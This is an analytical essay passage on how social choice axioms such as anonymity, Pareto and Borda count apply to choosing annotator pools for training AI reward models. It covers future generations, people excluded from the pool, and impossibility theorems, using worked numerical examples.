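Suppose a couple asks a chatbot whether to have a child now or wait three years until they have a bigger flat. Answer a is to have the child now, and answer b is to wait. If the couple follow a, they will have a daughter, Alma, whereas following b will lead to a son, Bruno, who will have his own bedroom. Both children would have good lives. The annotators who compare a and b have far less at stake than either child.

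### Voters who do not exist yet

The nanny in Madrid is easier to include than Alma and Bruno. She already has preferences about what a chatbot says about her, a developer can estimate how many people are in her position, and she exists whichever answer the developer favours. None of this is true of Alma and Bruno, which causes problems for anonymity and both Pareto conditions.

The children have no preferences to enter in a profile. A developer might list them as indifferent, but weak Pareto never requires anything if even one voter is always indifferent. Strong Pareto would require the same things as it does when only the living are counted. Anonymity doesn't help the children either, because they have no preferences to swap.

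The number of future people is also unknown. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 living people favour using up a scarce mineral, 300 oppose it, and everyone born later would oppose it. If the developer counts 300 future people, the living majority wins 700–600. If it counts 500, the majority loses 700–800. Anonymity doesn't help the developer choose between these figures, because it applies only to comparisons between profiles with the same number of entries.

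The hardest problem is that the decision may determine who will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who wait three years to conceive will have a different child. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes Parfit applying this point to public policy. A change in economic policy alters whom people marry and when they conceive. After three centuries, Parfit thought, there might be nobody in the community who would have been born whichever policy was chosen. A popular chatbot could presumably have similar effects if it influences when people go out, move house or meet.

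Voting axioms assume the electorate is fixed before the result, but here the result determines the electorate. Suppose all living people are indifferent between a and b, and a good life is better for a child than never existing. If the developer chooses a, the electorate is the living plus a child, Alma, and strong Pareto requires a to rank above b. If it chooses b, Bruno is born instead, and strong Pareto requires b to rank above a. Strong Pareto therefore ranks whichever answer the developer chooses above the other. The developer could include both children in the electorate in advance, but one of them would never exist, and because they would disagree, neither Pareto condition would require either ranking.

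### Baum's account of standing

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three decisions involved in making an AI system follow society's values: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Hiring annotators usually settles standing and measurement together, since a person whose judgments nobody collects has no influence. If the two are decided separately, people who cannot give feedback can still have standing, with somebody else judging on their behalf.

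Baum illustrates standing with self-driving cars. Driving faster saves passengers time, while driving slower saves energy and reduces pollution, which benefits almost everyone else. He cites a study in which the cars' energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed. A car that learns how to drive from its passengers gives standing only to them, even though its pollution affects other people.

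Baum applies the same question to several groups who can't easily give feedback. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. He thinks excluding children may not matter greatly if their parents have standing, because parents invest so much in them. But young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so a chatbot that learned only from adults might talk about them differently. Later generations are less well protected, since people usually value distant events less than present ones. They could also vastly outnumber the living, because the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years.

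Animals exist now and show some of what they want through their behaviour, although people may misread it. Baum considers robots that manage livestock. If they learned only from people, they could continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse by following the managers' priorities in place of farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. If they also learned from the animals, they might find kinder methods, or even conclude that they should set the animals free.

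AI systems might one day have a claim too, but a system with standing could gain votes by being copied. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), argue that an AI would need to meet standards for acting as an agent and for having interests of its own. They are unsure whether any AI ever will.

Baum concludes that designers have to decide who has standing themselves, because if they left this to the AI, they would first have to choose whom it asks, as in Whelan's regress. He thinks this weakens the case for having the AI follow society's views instead of programming in an ethical theory, although the theory's supporters must also decide whose welfare it covers.

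This is a good answer to a developer who hopes that enough data will settle the matter. But it doesn't imply that developers must have the final word, because a legislature or an independent panel could choose for them. Developers can also unknowingly decide who has standing. A company that never thinks about animals gives them no standing, just as if it had deliberately excluded them.

### Votes for the unborn

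The all-affected principle seems to favour including future people, since when people are born is no better a reason to ignore their interests than where they live. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) holds that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who votes, though there should be limits on what they vote about. His earlier proposal to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect seems to cover both Alma and Bruno. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, and later Andrew Dobson, suggested reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of future generations.

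Tännsjö rejects such seats because representatives should answer to the people they represent, and the unborn can't hold anyone to account. He also argues that political decisions don't affect people several generations away, in the ordinary sense of making them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. His argument divides future people into three groups:

- **Necessary people** will exist whatever we decide. We can affect them, but after a few generations there are hardly any.
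- **Actual people** will exist because of what we decide. The alternative for them was never to exist, so the decision has not made them worse off.
- **Merely possible people** would have existed if we had decided differently. They never exist, so nothing can happen to them.

If this is right, the all-affected principle doesn't give remote generations a vote, so the fact that their votes can't be collected is not an objection to the principle.

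Critics have objected to Tännsjö that people living near a leaking nuclear waste dump in 500 years will surely want it not to leak. He replies that if their lives are worth living, they should be glad we chose the policy that led to their birth. He still thinks careless disposal is wrong, but says its wrongness can't depend on harm to anyone in particular.

This reply works only if the decision changes who is born before it does any damage. Tännsjö accepts that someone who hides a tin of poisoned food can harm whoever eats it generations later, but thinks such cases have little relevance to politics. They may be more relevant to software. A hidden flaw in a widely copied program could affect nobody's life until the program fails, and then harm people who would have existed anyway.

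Beckman favours the all-subjected principle, which gives future people a weaker claim because a law passed today binds them only if it is still in force, and their own parliament can normally repeal it. A constitution that is almost impossible to amend is a harder case. People born in 2060 won't be subject to a chatbot that its developer retired in 2030, though they may live with its effects.

In his chapter of Bowman's collection, Arrhenius works out what would happen if future people had votes. He imagines that each possible person has a guardian angel who votes for whatever is best for that person, with a weight proportional to the person's stake. The result depends on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing.

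Tännsjö considers a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose each happy life is worth 80 units and each of the others 1. The table adds a second case in which the population with barely worthwhile lives is much larger, and leaves out the votes of people already alive.

| How the angels vote | 10 billion at 80 against 11 billion at 1 | 10 billion at 80 against 1,000 billion at 1 |
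|---|---|---|
| One vote each, if existing can be better | The larger population wins, 11 to 10 | The larger population wins, 1,000 to 10 |
| Votes weighted by stakes, if existing can be better | The happier population wins, 800 to 11 | The larger population wins, 1,000 to 800 |
| If existing can't be better or worse | Nobody has a stake | Nobody has a stake |

Weighting by stakes again selects the option with the greater total well-being, as total utilitarianism does. It therefore leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Arrhenius says this could be a reason to reject this kind of representation or a new reason to accept the conclusion, which Tännsjö accepts anyway. If existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, only people who exist under both options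 have a stake, so in practice the living usually decide.

A developer that wants to give Alma and Bruno votes therefore has to answer a disputed philosophical question first.

Tännsjö would rather ask the living what would be morally right than try to reconstruct the votes of the unborn. In annotation, this corresponds to Coyne's evidence model. The developer doesn't have to list future voters, but it can't tell whether the jury theorem's conditions hold when nobody can check the annotators' answers about the distant future. Tännsjö leaves open how to make such a process reliable. *Representing future generations* (2010) suggests a more modest task, in which the living act as trustees of the democratic process for those who come later. A developer could follow this suggestion by keeping good records of its annotators and avoiding commitments that its successors can't reverse.

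### Judging on someone else's behalf

If future people have standing, Baum thinks somebody alive will probably have to act as their proxy. He compares this to a voter who can't attend a meeting and lets a trusted associate vote instead. Unlike future people, though, the voter can choose the associate and complain afterwards.

A developer could ask all its annotators to judge answers on behalf of later generations. The wording would matter, because "Which answer would people in 2060 prefer?" calls for a prediction and "Which answer would be better for them?" for a moral judgment. Annotators might instead report how much they themselves care about the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that tried to measure this and found yearly discount rates from −6% to infinity. Much of the variation apparently came from the method of measurement. At −6%, a loss of 100 units in 50 years counts as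 a loss of about 2,200 today. At 5% it counts as about 9, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing.

Alternatively, a developer could appoint particular people to represent future people. In *Political Representation of Future Generations*, Zwarthoed (2018) asks how many representatives there should be. If their number were proportional to the possible number of future people, they could outvote all the other annotators, but a single representative in a large pool would have almost no effect.

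In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017) tested what one representative can do in a small group. They recruited 210 students at a Japanese university and analysed the decisions of 180. These 180 formed 12 chains, each with five successive generations of three people. Every generation had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money among its members. The first generation could take 3,600 yen under option A or 2,700 yen under option B. Choosing A reduced both amounts by 900 yen for the next generation, while choosing B left them unchanged. The reductions accumulated, so if the first two generations both chose A, the third could get at most 1,800 yen.

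In seven of the chains, one member of each generation was told to negotiate on behalf of the generations that followed. This representative was still paid out of their own group's money, so they had no financial reason to take the role seriously. Groups with a representative chose B in 21 of 35 cases (60%), compared with 7 of 25 (28%) in groups without one.

The representatives also seem to have persuaded others. At the end of the discussion, 23 of 33 representatives favoured B, as did 36 of the 67 other members of their groups. In the groups without a representative, 21 of 75 people favoured B. The effect appeared mainly in groups where at least one member had not shown, in a separate questionnaire, a general tendency to share fairly. When all three members had shown this tendency, about half the groups chose B with or without a representative.

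Annotators usually work alone, which would remove much of this effect. Suppose a third of a pool act as representatives and favour B at the same rate as representatives did in the experiment, while the rest judge like the groups without representatives. About 42% of the judgments would then favour B, compared with 59% of people in the groups with representatives. A reward model would therefore score A higher if fitted to the pool's judgments, but B higher if fitted to those of the groups with representatives. A developer that wants the benefit of representatives should probably let annotators discuss the answers before they judge.

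The size of the effect is uncertain. Each generation could see its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors expected.

The experiment shows that a representative can make people give more weight to the interests of those who come later, but not whether a representative would judge those interests accurately, because the game made them obvious. Participants knew what the next generation wanted (more money), how many members it had (three) and that those members existed (they were already sitting in the waiting room).

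The researchers' wider programme, Future Design, has also used this role-play in the Japanese town of Yahaba. The Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design* reports that six months later, the people who had represented future generations felt they had reconciled present and future interests. Their satisfaction is encouraging, but no one can yet ask Yahaba's future residents whether they agree.

A developer could test proxies' accuracy indirectly by asking older annotators to predict which answers 20-year-olds prefer, then asking the 20-year-olds. Annotators who predict poorly would be a poor choice to speak for people born in 2060, but even accurate ones might misjudge what those people would prefer, since today's 20-year-olds live in the same world as the annotators.

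### Old comparisons in new models

Past annotators already act for people who came after them, usually without having agreed to. A developer can reuse comparisons for years or publish them for others to use, as Anthropic did with data that Meta later used for Llama 2. An annotator who thought she was helping to improve one chatbot may therefore influence models that people use long after she has changed her mind.

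Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons from 2026 about the couple's question, and 70% of them favour waiting. In 2036 it collects 50,000 more, and 40% of those favour waiting. If the developer gives all 150,000 equal weight in training, 60% favour waiting, and the score gap is 0.41 in favour of b. If it trains only on the new ones, the gap is 0.41 in favour of a. For the combined data to split evenly, the developer would need 200,000 new comparisons instead of 50,000, with 40% still favouring waiting.

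A change in annotators' judgments needn't mean that opinion has shifted. The developer may have recruited in different countries, or housing may have become cheaper, so that waiting no longer makes sense. To find out, the developer could give a sample of the old pairs to new annotators recruited in the same way as before. Old judgments about whether a sum is correct can stay in the data, while those about family life or manners may need replacing.

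Some past annotators will have died. *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle* (2020) argues that the all-affected principle includes the dead because they can be harmed. The possibility of harm might be a reason to respect their wishes about whether a chatbot may imitate them, but it hardly gives them a continuing say in when other people should have children.

Collecting new comparisons lets young people influence a model once they are old enough to become annotators, but it doesn't guarantee a better pool. Baum describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the Twitter users who talked to it and soon produced obscenities, because a vocal minority had done most of the training. A developer that constantly updates its model with feedback from whoever turns up could have very recent data from the wrong people.

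New annotators may also have grown up with earlier models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that living people can influence what future people want. If chatbots spend 20 years advising couples to wait, annotators in 2046 may favour waiting partly because of that advice. Their agreement with the annotators of 2026 would then be weak evidence that the earlier pool had represented them well.

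New data also arrives too late to change irreversible decisions. If the couple follow answer a, Bruno will never join any annotator pool. Alma could join one at 18 and influence what a chatbot tells other couples, but not what it told her parents.

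## What anonymity and Pareto certify about people outside the pool

When a developer proves that its training satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto for its annotators, only part of that proof applies to the other people the model affects, such as the nanny in Madrid and the coffee farmer.

### A pool with too many frequent users

Suppose a model affects 1,000 people in a town, 400 of whom use it often. Somebody asks it to write a complaint to a delivery company about one of its drivers. Answer a is a finished letter, while answer b is a preliminary question about what the driver did. Eighty percent of the frequent users prefer a, compared with only 20% of the other 600 people, who include the driver.

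The developer recruits 100 annotators from the town through its app, and 80 of them are frequent users. The annotators are otherwise typical of their groups, and each judges the pair once, so a gets 64 + 4 = 68 votes. In the whole town, 320 + 120 = 440 people, or 44%, prefer a.

The reward model therefore scores a higher than b by ln(0.68/0.32), about 0.75. Comparisons from the whole town would give a gap of ln(0.44/0.56), about −0.24, and put b first. The order flips once frequent users make up more than half of the pool. Reweighting the annotators could correct the mismatch.

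Anonymity holds in this pool because the count stays at 68 if two annotators swap preferences. Weak Pareto also holds, because it requires nothing when the annotators disagree. The developer could truthfully report that a reward model that puts a first satisfies both axioms, although 560 of the 1,000 people affected prefer b.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to measure how much the town loses from this. They compare a person's benefit from a model with the benefit of choosing between the two answers at random. If everyone cares equally about this pair of answers, a person's gain is the probability of getting their preferred answer, minus one half. The table is for a model that was equally likely to give either answer before this training. As before, β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

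| | Trained on the pool (80% frequent users) | Trained on the whole town (40% frequent users) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons favouring a | 68% | 44% |
| Score gap, r(a) − r(b) | 0.75 | −0.24 |
| Probability of a, β = 1 | 68% | 44% |
| Average gain in the town, β = 1 | −0.022 | 0.007 |
| Probability of a, β = 5 | 98% | 23% |
| Average gain in the town, β = 5 | −0.057 | 0.032 |

With the skewed pool, a stronger push more than doubles the town's average loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues show more generally that a stronger push benefits people whose preferences match the model's and harms people whose preferences oppose the model's. They assume that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

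### When everyone affected agrees

The arguments from here to the discussion of drawing pools by lot are simple deductions from the definitions, not theorems from the literature. They assume that the pool S leaves out at least one member of the affected population N and that the result depends only on the preferences of the people in S.

If all the annotators belong to N, weak Pareto over S implies weak Pareto over N. When everyone in N strictly prefers b to a, so does everyone in S, so weak Pareto over S requires b to rank above a, as weak Pareto over N does. If all 1,000 people in the town want the model to ask what happened first, the developer's guarantee covers the driver as well as the annotators.

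This guarantee rarely applies, because it requires everyone to agree. If each person independently has a 99% chance of preferring b, the probability that all 40 people in a group prefer it is about 67%, but for 1,000 people it is about 0.004%. The guarantee is also easy to provide, since a developer that copied a single resident's preferences would satisfy weak Pareto over the whole town.

The implication fails if some annotators lie outside N. Suppose the whole town prefers b, but the pool includes contractors abroad who prefer a and whom the model will never affect. The pool is then not unanimous, so weak Pareto over S allows the developer to rank a first against the wishes of everyone affected. If the pool contains only such contractors, the axiom requires that ranking. The same problem arises when the voters are written principles, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's work, because none of those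 voters is in N.

Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity for whole populations requires that if everyone prefers b to a by more than some margin, b's score must exceed a's by more than that margin. Weak Pareto over the pool does not guarantee this, since it fixes only the order of the scores, not the distance between them.

### Details that matter only to an outsider

A ranking can satisfy strong Pareto over the pool S but violate it over the affected population N. Suppose the developer compares two finished letters, one that names the driver and one that gives his staff number. In the town, only the driver cares which letter the model writes, and he prefers the one with the number. Strong Pareto over N therefore requires the letter with the number to rank first. But every annotator is indifferent, so the developer can satisfy strong Pareto over S and still rank the letter with the name first.

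Every rule that depends only on the annotators' preferences has this problem. If staff numbers often got mixed up, the driver might prefer to be named, and strong Pareto over N would then require the opposite order. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same result in both and violates strong Pareto over N in at least one.

Forcing annotators to choose doesn't help the driver, because the annotators would have to record preferences they don't have. If most of them clicked on whichever letter appeared on the left, the reward model would learn from the layout of the screen.

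### Five annotators and 95 other people

Suppose the affected population has 100 members. Five prefer a, the other 95 prefer b, and the pool consists of those five. Weak Pareto over S requires a to rank above b, even though 95 people prefer b. Because the 100 people disagree, weak Pareto over N doesn't constrain how a and b are ranked. A developer that ranked b first would satisfy the 95 but violate weak Pareto over S.

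If the developer drew five of the 100 people at random, the chance of drawing exactly these five would be about one in 75 million. But recruitment that depends on people's preferences could easily produce this pool, for example if a screening test accepted only applicants who chose a.

### Swaps between annotators and outsiders

Anonymity over the affected population fails more severely. Suppose that anyone could hold any preferences and that some affected people are outside the annotator pool S. Then a rule that depends only on the preferences of people in S can satisfy anonymity only by giving the same result whatever anyone prefers.

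1. Start from any profile, and choose any new preferences for Ana.
2. Give those new preferences to Omar. The result stays the same, because it doesn't depend on him.
3. Let Ana and Omar swap preferences. Anonymity over N says that the result still stays the same.
4. Ana now has the new preferences and no other annotator has changed, so changing her preferences made no difference.
5. Repeat this for each of the other annotators. Any set of preferences in the pool can become any other without changing the result.

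A constant rule like this violates weak Pareto, which requires ranking a first if everyone prefers a and b first if everyone prefers b. So no rule that depends only on S satisfies both anonymity and weak Pareto over N.

Suppose an annotator in the town prefers a, the driver prefers b, and they swap preferences. The pool's vote changes from 68–32 to 67–33, and the score gap falls from 0.75 to 0.71. Anonymity over the town would require the gap to stay the same.

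Because the argument requires only one outsider, it applies equally to a pool of five and to a pool that includes everyone in the world except Omar, though the second would usually represent people far better. A developer therefore can't use anonymity over N to tell a good pool from a bad one.

### Drawing the pool by lot

A random draw restores anonymity in one sense. Suppose the developer draws 100 of the 1,000 people, with every group of 100 equally likely, then applies a rule that is anonymous within the pool. Before the draw, the probability of each result stays the same if Ana and Omar swap preferences.

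If a pool contains both Ana and Omar, the swap doesn't change the result, because the rule is anonymous within the pool. If it contains neither, the swap doesn't affect it. Every pool with Ana but not Omar has a matching pool in which Omar takes her place. The two pools are equally likely, and after the swap each gives the result that the other gave before, so the overall probabilities don't change.

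Once the developer has drawn the names, the pool is fixed and the earlier argument applies. People had equal chances of influence before the draw, but afterward only those in the pool have any.

A random draw also makes a reversal less likely. In the town, about 8% of random pools of 100 would contain a majority for a, as would less than 0.1% of random pools of 400. These figures assume that everyone drawn agrees to take part. If people who rarely use the model tend to decline, the people who judge answers are no longer a uniform random sample.

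Wojtowicz and colleagues study the smallest random pool, which has one member, as a random dictatorship that picks one person by lottery and follows that person's preferences. They prove that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, and that a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effect on everyone. Ordinary preference training amounts to such a lottery if annotators always choose the answer they prefer and the same pool judges every question. In the table above, when β is 1, the model writes answer a 68% of the time, as often as a randomly chosen annotator would pick it. Each of the 100 annotators has a 1% chance of deciding, but the driver has no chance because only annotators are in the lottery.

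### Unanimous annotators can still lose

Weak Pareto can extend from the pool to the town only if training satisfies it in the pool. Training can fail to do so if the reward model can't represent what the annotators want. In an example adapted from Nasipuri and colleagues, three answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and every annotator likes the medium one best. If the score is a fixed weight times the length, the medium answer can never score higher than both of the others.

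Ge and colleagues rule out this explanation by assuming that a weighted sum of the fixed features could reproduce each annotator's ranking. They also assume that everyone ranks all the answers. Even under these assumptions, training can reverse a unanimous preference. The table gives a numerical example of their construction, with the two features labeled firmness and detail. Two-thirds of the annotators like both features but value detail three times as much as firmness, and the rest simply dislike firmness.

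| Answer | Firmness | Detail | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.94 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.47 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

Everyone prefers z′ to z, the majority for its extra detail and the minority because it is slightly less firm. Yet the reward model scores z higher. (The construction also has near-copies of x and y, which the table omits.)

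This happens because rankings give the order of the answers but not the distances between them. The majority ranks x, y and z in that order and the minority ranks them in reverse, so every pair splits two to one and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. The firmness values, 2, 1 and 0, are already evenly spaced, so detail gets almost no weight. The fitted score rises with firmness, so z′, which is slightly less firm than z, scores below it. Because z′ and z are so similar, getting their order wrong adds very little to the loss.

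Nasipuri and colleagues point out an incorrect set of weights in the published proof. The error is easy to correct, and the numbers above use the corrected weights. The theorem also covers many loss functions besides the usual one. Training on majority verdicts instead of individual comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses linear scores and depends only on majority verdicts violates weak Pareto in some cases.

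Their version of Copeland's rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position it takes the remaining answer that wins the most head-to-head contests, provided that some set of weights can place it there while preserving the positions already filled and every unanimous preference. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise majority consistency, meaning that if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that the scores can express, the rule returns that ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues note that if no set of weights satisfies all the unanimous preferences, the rule can't fill even the first position.

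In the town, this rule would rank a above b, because 68 of the 100 annotators prefer a. It protects the annotators better than standard training does, but it gives no added protection to the 560 people who prefer b.

Real reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy show that small neural networks, with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters, can also reverse unanimous preferences. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the type of network behind language models. They prove that a bad set of answers exists for each size of network, but not how often developers encounter one.

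Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often two linear methods reversed a group's preferences, using a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. A standard fit with linear scores reversed unanimous preferences fairly rarely (2.24%) but often reversed other majority preferences (22.71%). Their own linear method reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%, though they tested both methods on the same rankings they had used for fitting.

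However, Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable when voters fall into two camps, because the result jumps from one camp's ideal to the other's as soon as the other camp becomes the majority. In the town, the model's behaviour would depend heavily on whether frequent users made up 49% or 51% of the pool.

### What Borda scores leave out

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, standard training scores the preferred answer higher, provided the reward model can give each answer any score. This is because training then ranks answers by Borda count, which adds up each answer's wins against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result about Borda count in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear, and add a small penalty on large scores so that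 a best fit always exists.

At the best fit, ignoring the small penalty, each answer's total predicted wins against the others equal its observed wins. Predicted wins rise with an answer's score, so the answer with more observed wins has the higher score. Weak Pareto follows if each annotator ranks the answers consistently. If everyone prefers a to b, then in each annotator's ranking a beats b and every answer that b beats, so a has more wins.

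Siththaranjan and colleagues mainly study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often.

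One possible problem is that the company recruited the wrong pool. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and prefer an answer that omits the grant, while the rest prefer one that mentions it. The score gap between mentioning the grant and omitting it is then ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If only 40% of the affected students have high incomes, a representative pool would give a gap of about 0.41, which favours mentioning the grant.

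But suppose 80% of the affected students really do have high incomes. A perfectly representative pool would still give −1.39. If mentioning the grant lowers each high-income student's benefit by one unit and raises each low-income student's by ten, the average gain is 1.2 units per student. Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

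Borda scores also depend on which other answers are available. Suppose the developer in the town adds answers c and d, two worse versions of b. The 68 annotators who prefer a rank the answers a, b, c, d, and the other 32 rank them b, c, d, a. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, a gets 68 × 3 = 204 points and b gets 68 × 2 + 32 × 3 = 232. b scores higher, although 68 of the 100 annotators still prefer a. Hollender and Kraiczy report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) found a way to reweight the loss to protect it against near-copies.

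The 68 could also get their way by lying. If they all ranked b last, a would win with 204 points to c's 200. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives annotators this incentive to misreport their preferences. People outside the pool can't use this tactic because they don't submit rankings.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard applied to each pair. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data revealed that it mixed two standards.

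The ranges can also reduce how often a reward model scores a harmful answer above a safe one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the standard reward model did this 25.1% of the time. Another version of the method, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13.4% of the time.

This method can detect only disagreements that appear in the data. If all the town's annotators were frequent users, it might find the 80–20 split among them, but it couldn't find that most of their neighbours prefer b.

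### Impossibility theorems and the missing electorate

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses two theorems, by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, to argue that democratic preference training faces problems even when annotators represent the users perfectly.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the collective order of two options depend only on how voters order those two. Any such rule that satisfies both this condition and weak Pareto must always follow one particular voter, a dictator.

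Mishra gives an example in which 30% of annotators rank three outputs x, y, z, 45% rank them y, z, x, and 25% rank them z, x, y. Output y wins if only first choices count. If z is eliminated for having the fewest first choices and its supporters' votes go to their second choice, x wins with 55%. Mishra's text attributes these two winners to the wrong rules. Majorities also prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so no ranking agrees with every majority.

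Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model while respecting democratic norms. A developer can still choose which of Arrow's conditions to give up. Borda count violates independence, as the addition of c and d showed. According to Stanford's textbook, it satisfies a milder version, in which the group's ranking of two options can also depend on how many options each voter places between them. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input can't work, since the properties worth having depend on the decision.

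The conflict between anonymity and weak Pareto over the affected population is harder to escape, because it arises with only two options and doesn't depend on independence. Arrow's ban on dictators offers outsiders little protection. If three annotators decide by majority vote for a million people, none of them is a dictator. Mishra similarly notes that a rule giving all the power to two annotators would pass, and adds that a truly democratic procedure gives every annotator the same weight. If everyone affected must have the same weight, a rule that takes input from only some of them can comply only by ignoring that input. Mishra avoids this difficulty by assuming at the start that the pool is representative.

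Sen's theorem adds private choices. In Stanford's version, two people called Prude and Lewd disagree about a book. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each may choose whether to read the book, Prude's choice puts "nobody" above "Prude", and Lewd's puts "Lewd" above "nobody". Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so weak Pareto puts "Prude" above "Lewd". These three rankings form a cycle, so every outcome ranks below another.

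Mishra adapts Sen's theorem to an example in which two annotators rank three statements about a political party, but the example doesn't produce a contradiction. Choosing one of the statements would respect both annotators' claims without overriding any preference they share. Sen's theorem still holds, and it implies that a rule that always satisfies weak Pareto can't always protect the private choices of two or more people.

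Whether a particular case is contradictory depends on who is counted. If a librarian who would rather Lewd read the book than Prude joins the electorate, unanimity disappears and Lewd can read it without violating either condition. The driver might reasonably claim the right to decide whether a letter names him, but a rule that depends only on the annotators gives the same result whatever he wants.

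Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users. The town would learn little from the rule unless the developer also described the pool, because the same rule ranks a first with one mix of annotators and b first with another. A model built for frequent users might suit them well, but it would write even more letters about the driver without asking what he did.

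## What changes when annotators are added or removed

A developer that learns its pool contains too many frequent users can recruit other people or drop some of its annotators. Anonymity and Pareto apply to a fixed electorate, so the developer can't use its proofs of them to predict how either change will affect the results. Voting theorists use other axioms to compare results when electorates grow, shrink or merge.

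### Merging, joining and copying

Of 100 annotators in the town, 68 preferred a finished letter of complaint (a) and 32 preferred a question about what the driver did (b). The table defines three axioms and applies them to this pair of answers.

| Axiom | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | If two separate pools choose the same winner, so does their union | If 50 more people prefer a by 30 to 20, a wins the combined vote by 98 to 52 |
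| Participation | Joining never gives a voter a worse result than staying away | If b is ahead, nobody who prefers b can make a win by joining |
| Homogeneity | Copying the whole pool changes nothing | The vote becomes 136 to 64, and a still wins |

Majority rule between two answers satisfies all three. A fixed threshold can violate homogeneity. Suppose a developer blocks any answer that at least ten annotators find offensive. If six people in a pool of 50 object, the answer passes, but if the developer adds a copy of each annotator, twelve people in a pool of 100 object and the answer fails.

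Homogeneity also explains why a larger pool isn't necessarily better. If the developer hires 10,000 people through the same app and 68% of them prefer a, the reward model gets the same score gap as before.

### Scoring rules and separate pools

A scoring rule gives an answer a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking, and the answer with the most points wins. Borda count and plurality, which counts only first places, are both scoring rules. In 1975 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that, when there are three or more answers, a voting rule is a scoring rule exactly when it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. His proof covers rules that work for any finite electorate, have everyone rank all the answers and allow ties.

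Neutrality means that renaming the answers only renames the winner. When ties are possible, reinforcement requires that if any answers win in both pools, exactly those answers win in the union. Continuity concerns very large majorities. In the version used in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024), if enough copies of one pool join any other pool, every winner in the union must also win in the copied pool.

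Continuity can work against people a developer recruits late. Suppose the developer adds 100 townspeople who seldom use the model, 20 of whom prefer a. The pool now has 80 frequent users and 120 others, the same mix as the town, and a loses 88 to 112. If the developer then hires 200 more people through its app, in the same mix as the original pool, a leads again, 224 to 176.

In the idealised case where standard training amounts to a Borda count, it satisfies reinforcement, because an answer with the most points in each of two pools also has the most when the pools are combined. It also satisfies participation, because an annotator who ranks *a* above *b* gives more points to *a* than to *b* and so can't help *b* overtake *a*.

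That case requires annotators to compare all pairs equally often. When they don't, reinforcement can fail. In the next example, nobody compares a with b directly.

| | First pool | Second pool | Both pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats c | 9 of 10 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 79 of 110 (72%) |
| b beats c | 80 of 100 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 86 of 110 (78%) |

The reward model scores option a highest when it learns from either pool alone, but option b highest when it learns from both. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The second pool is less likely than the first to prefer a or b to c, and most of its comparisons involve a, so adding its data lowers a's score relative to b's. An auditor who recruits a second pool should therefore give it the same pairs as the first, in the same proportions.

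### Rules that follow the majority

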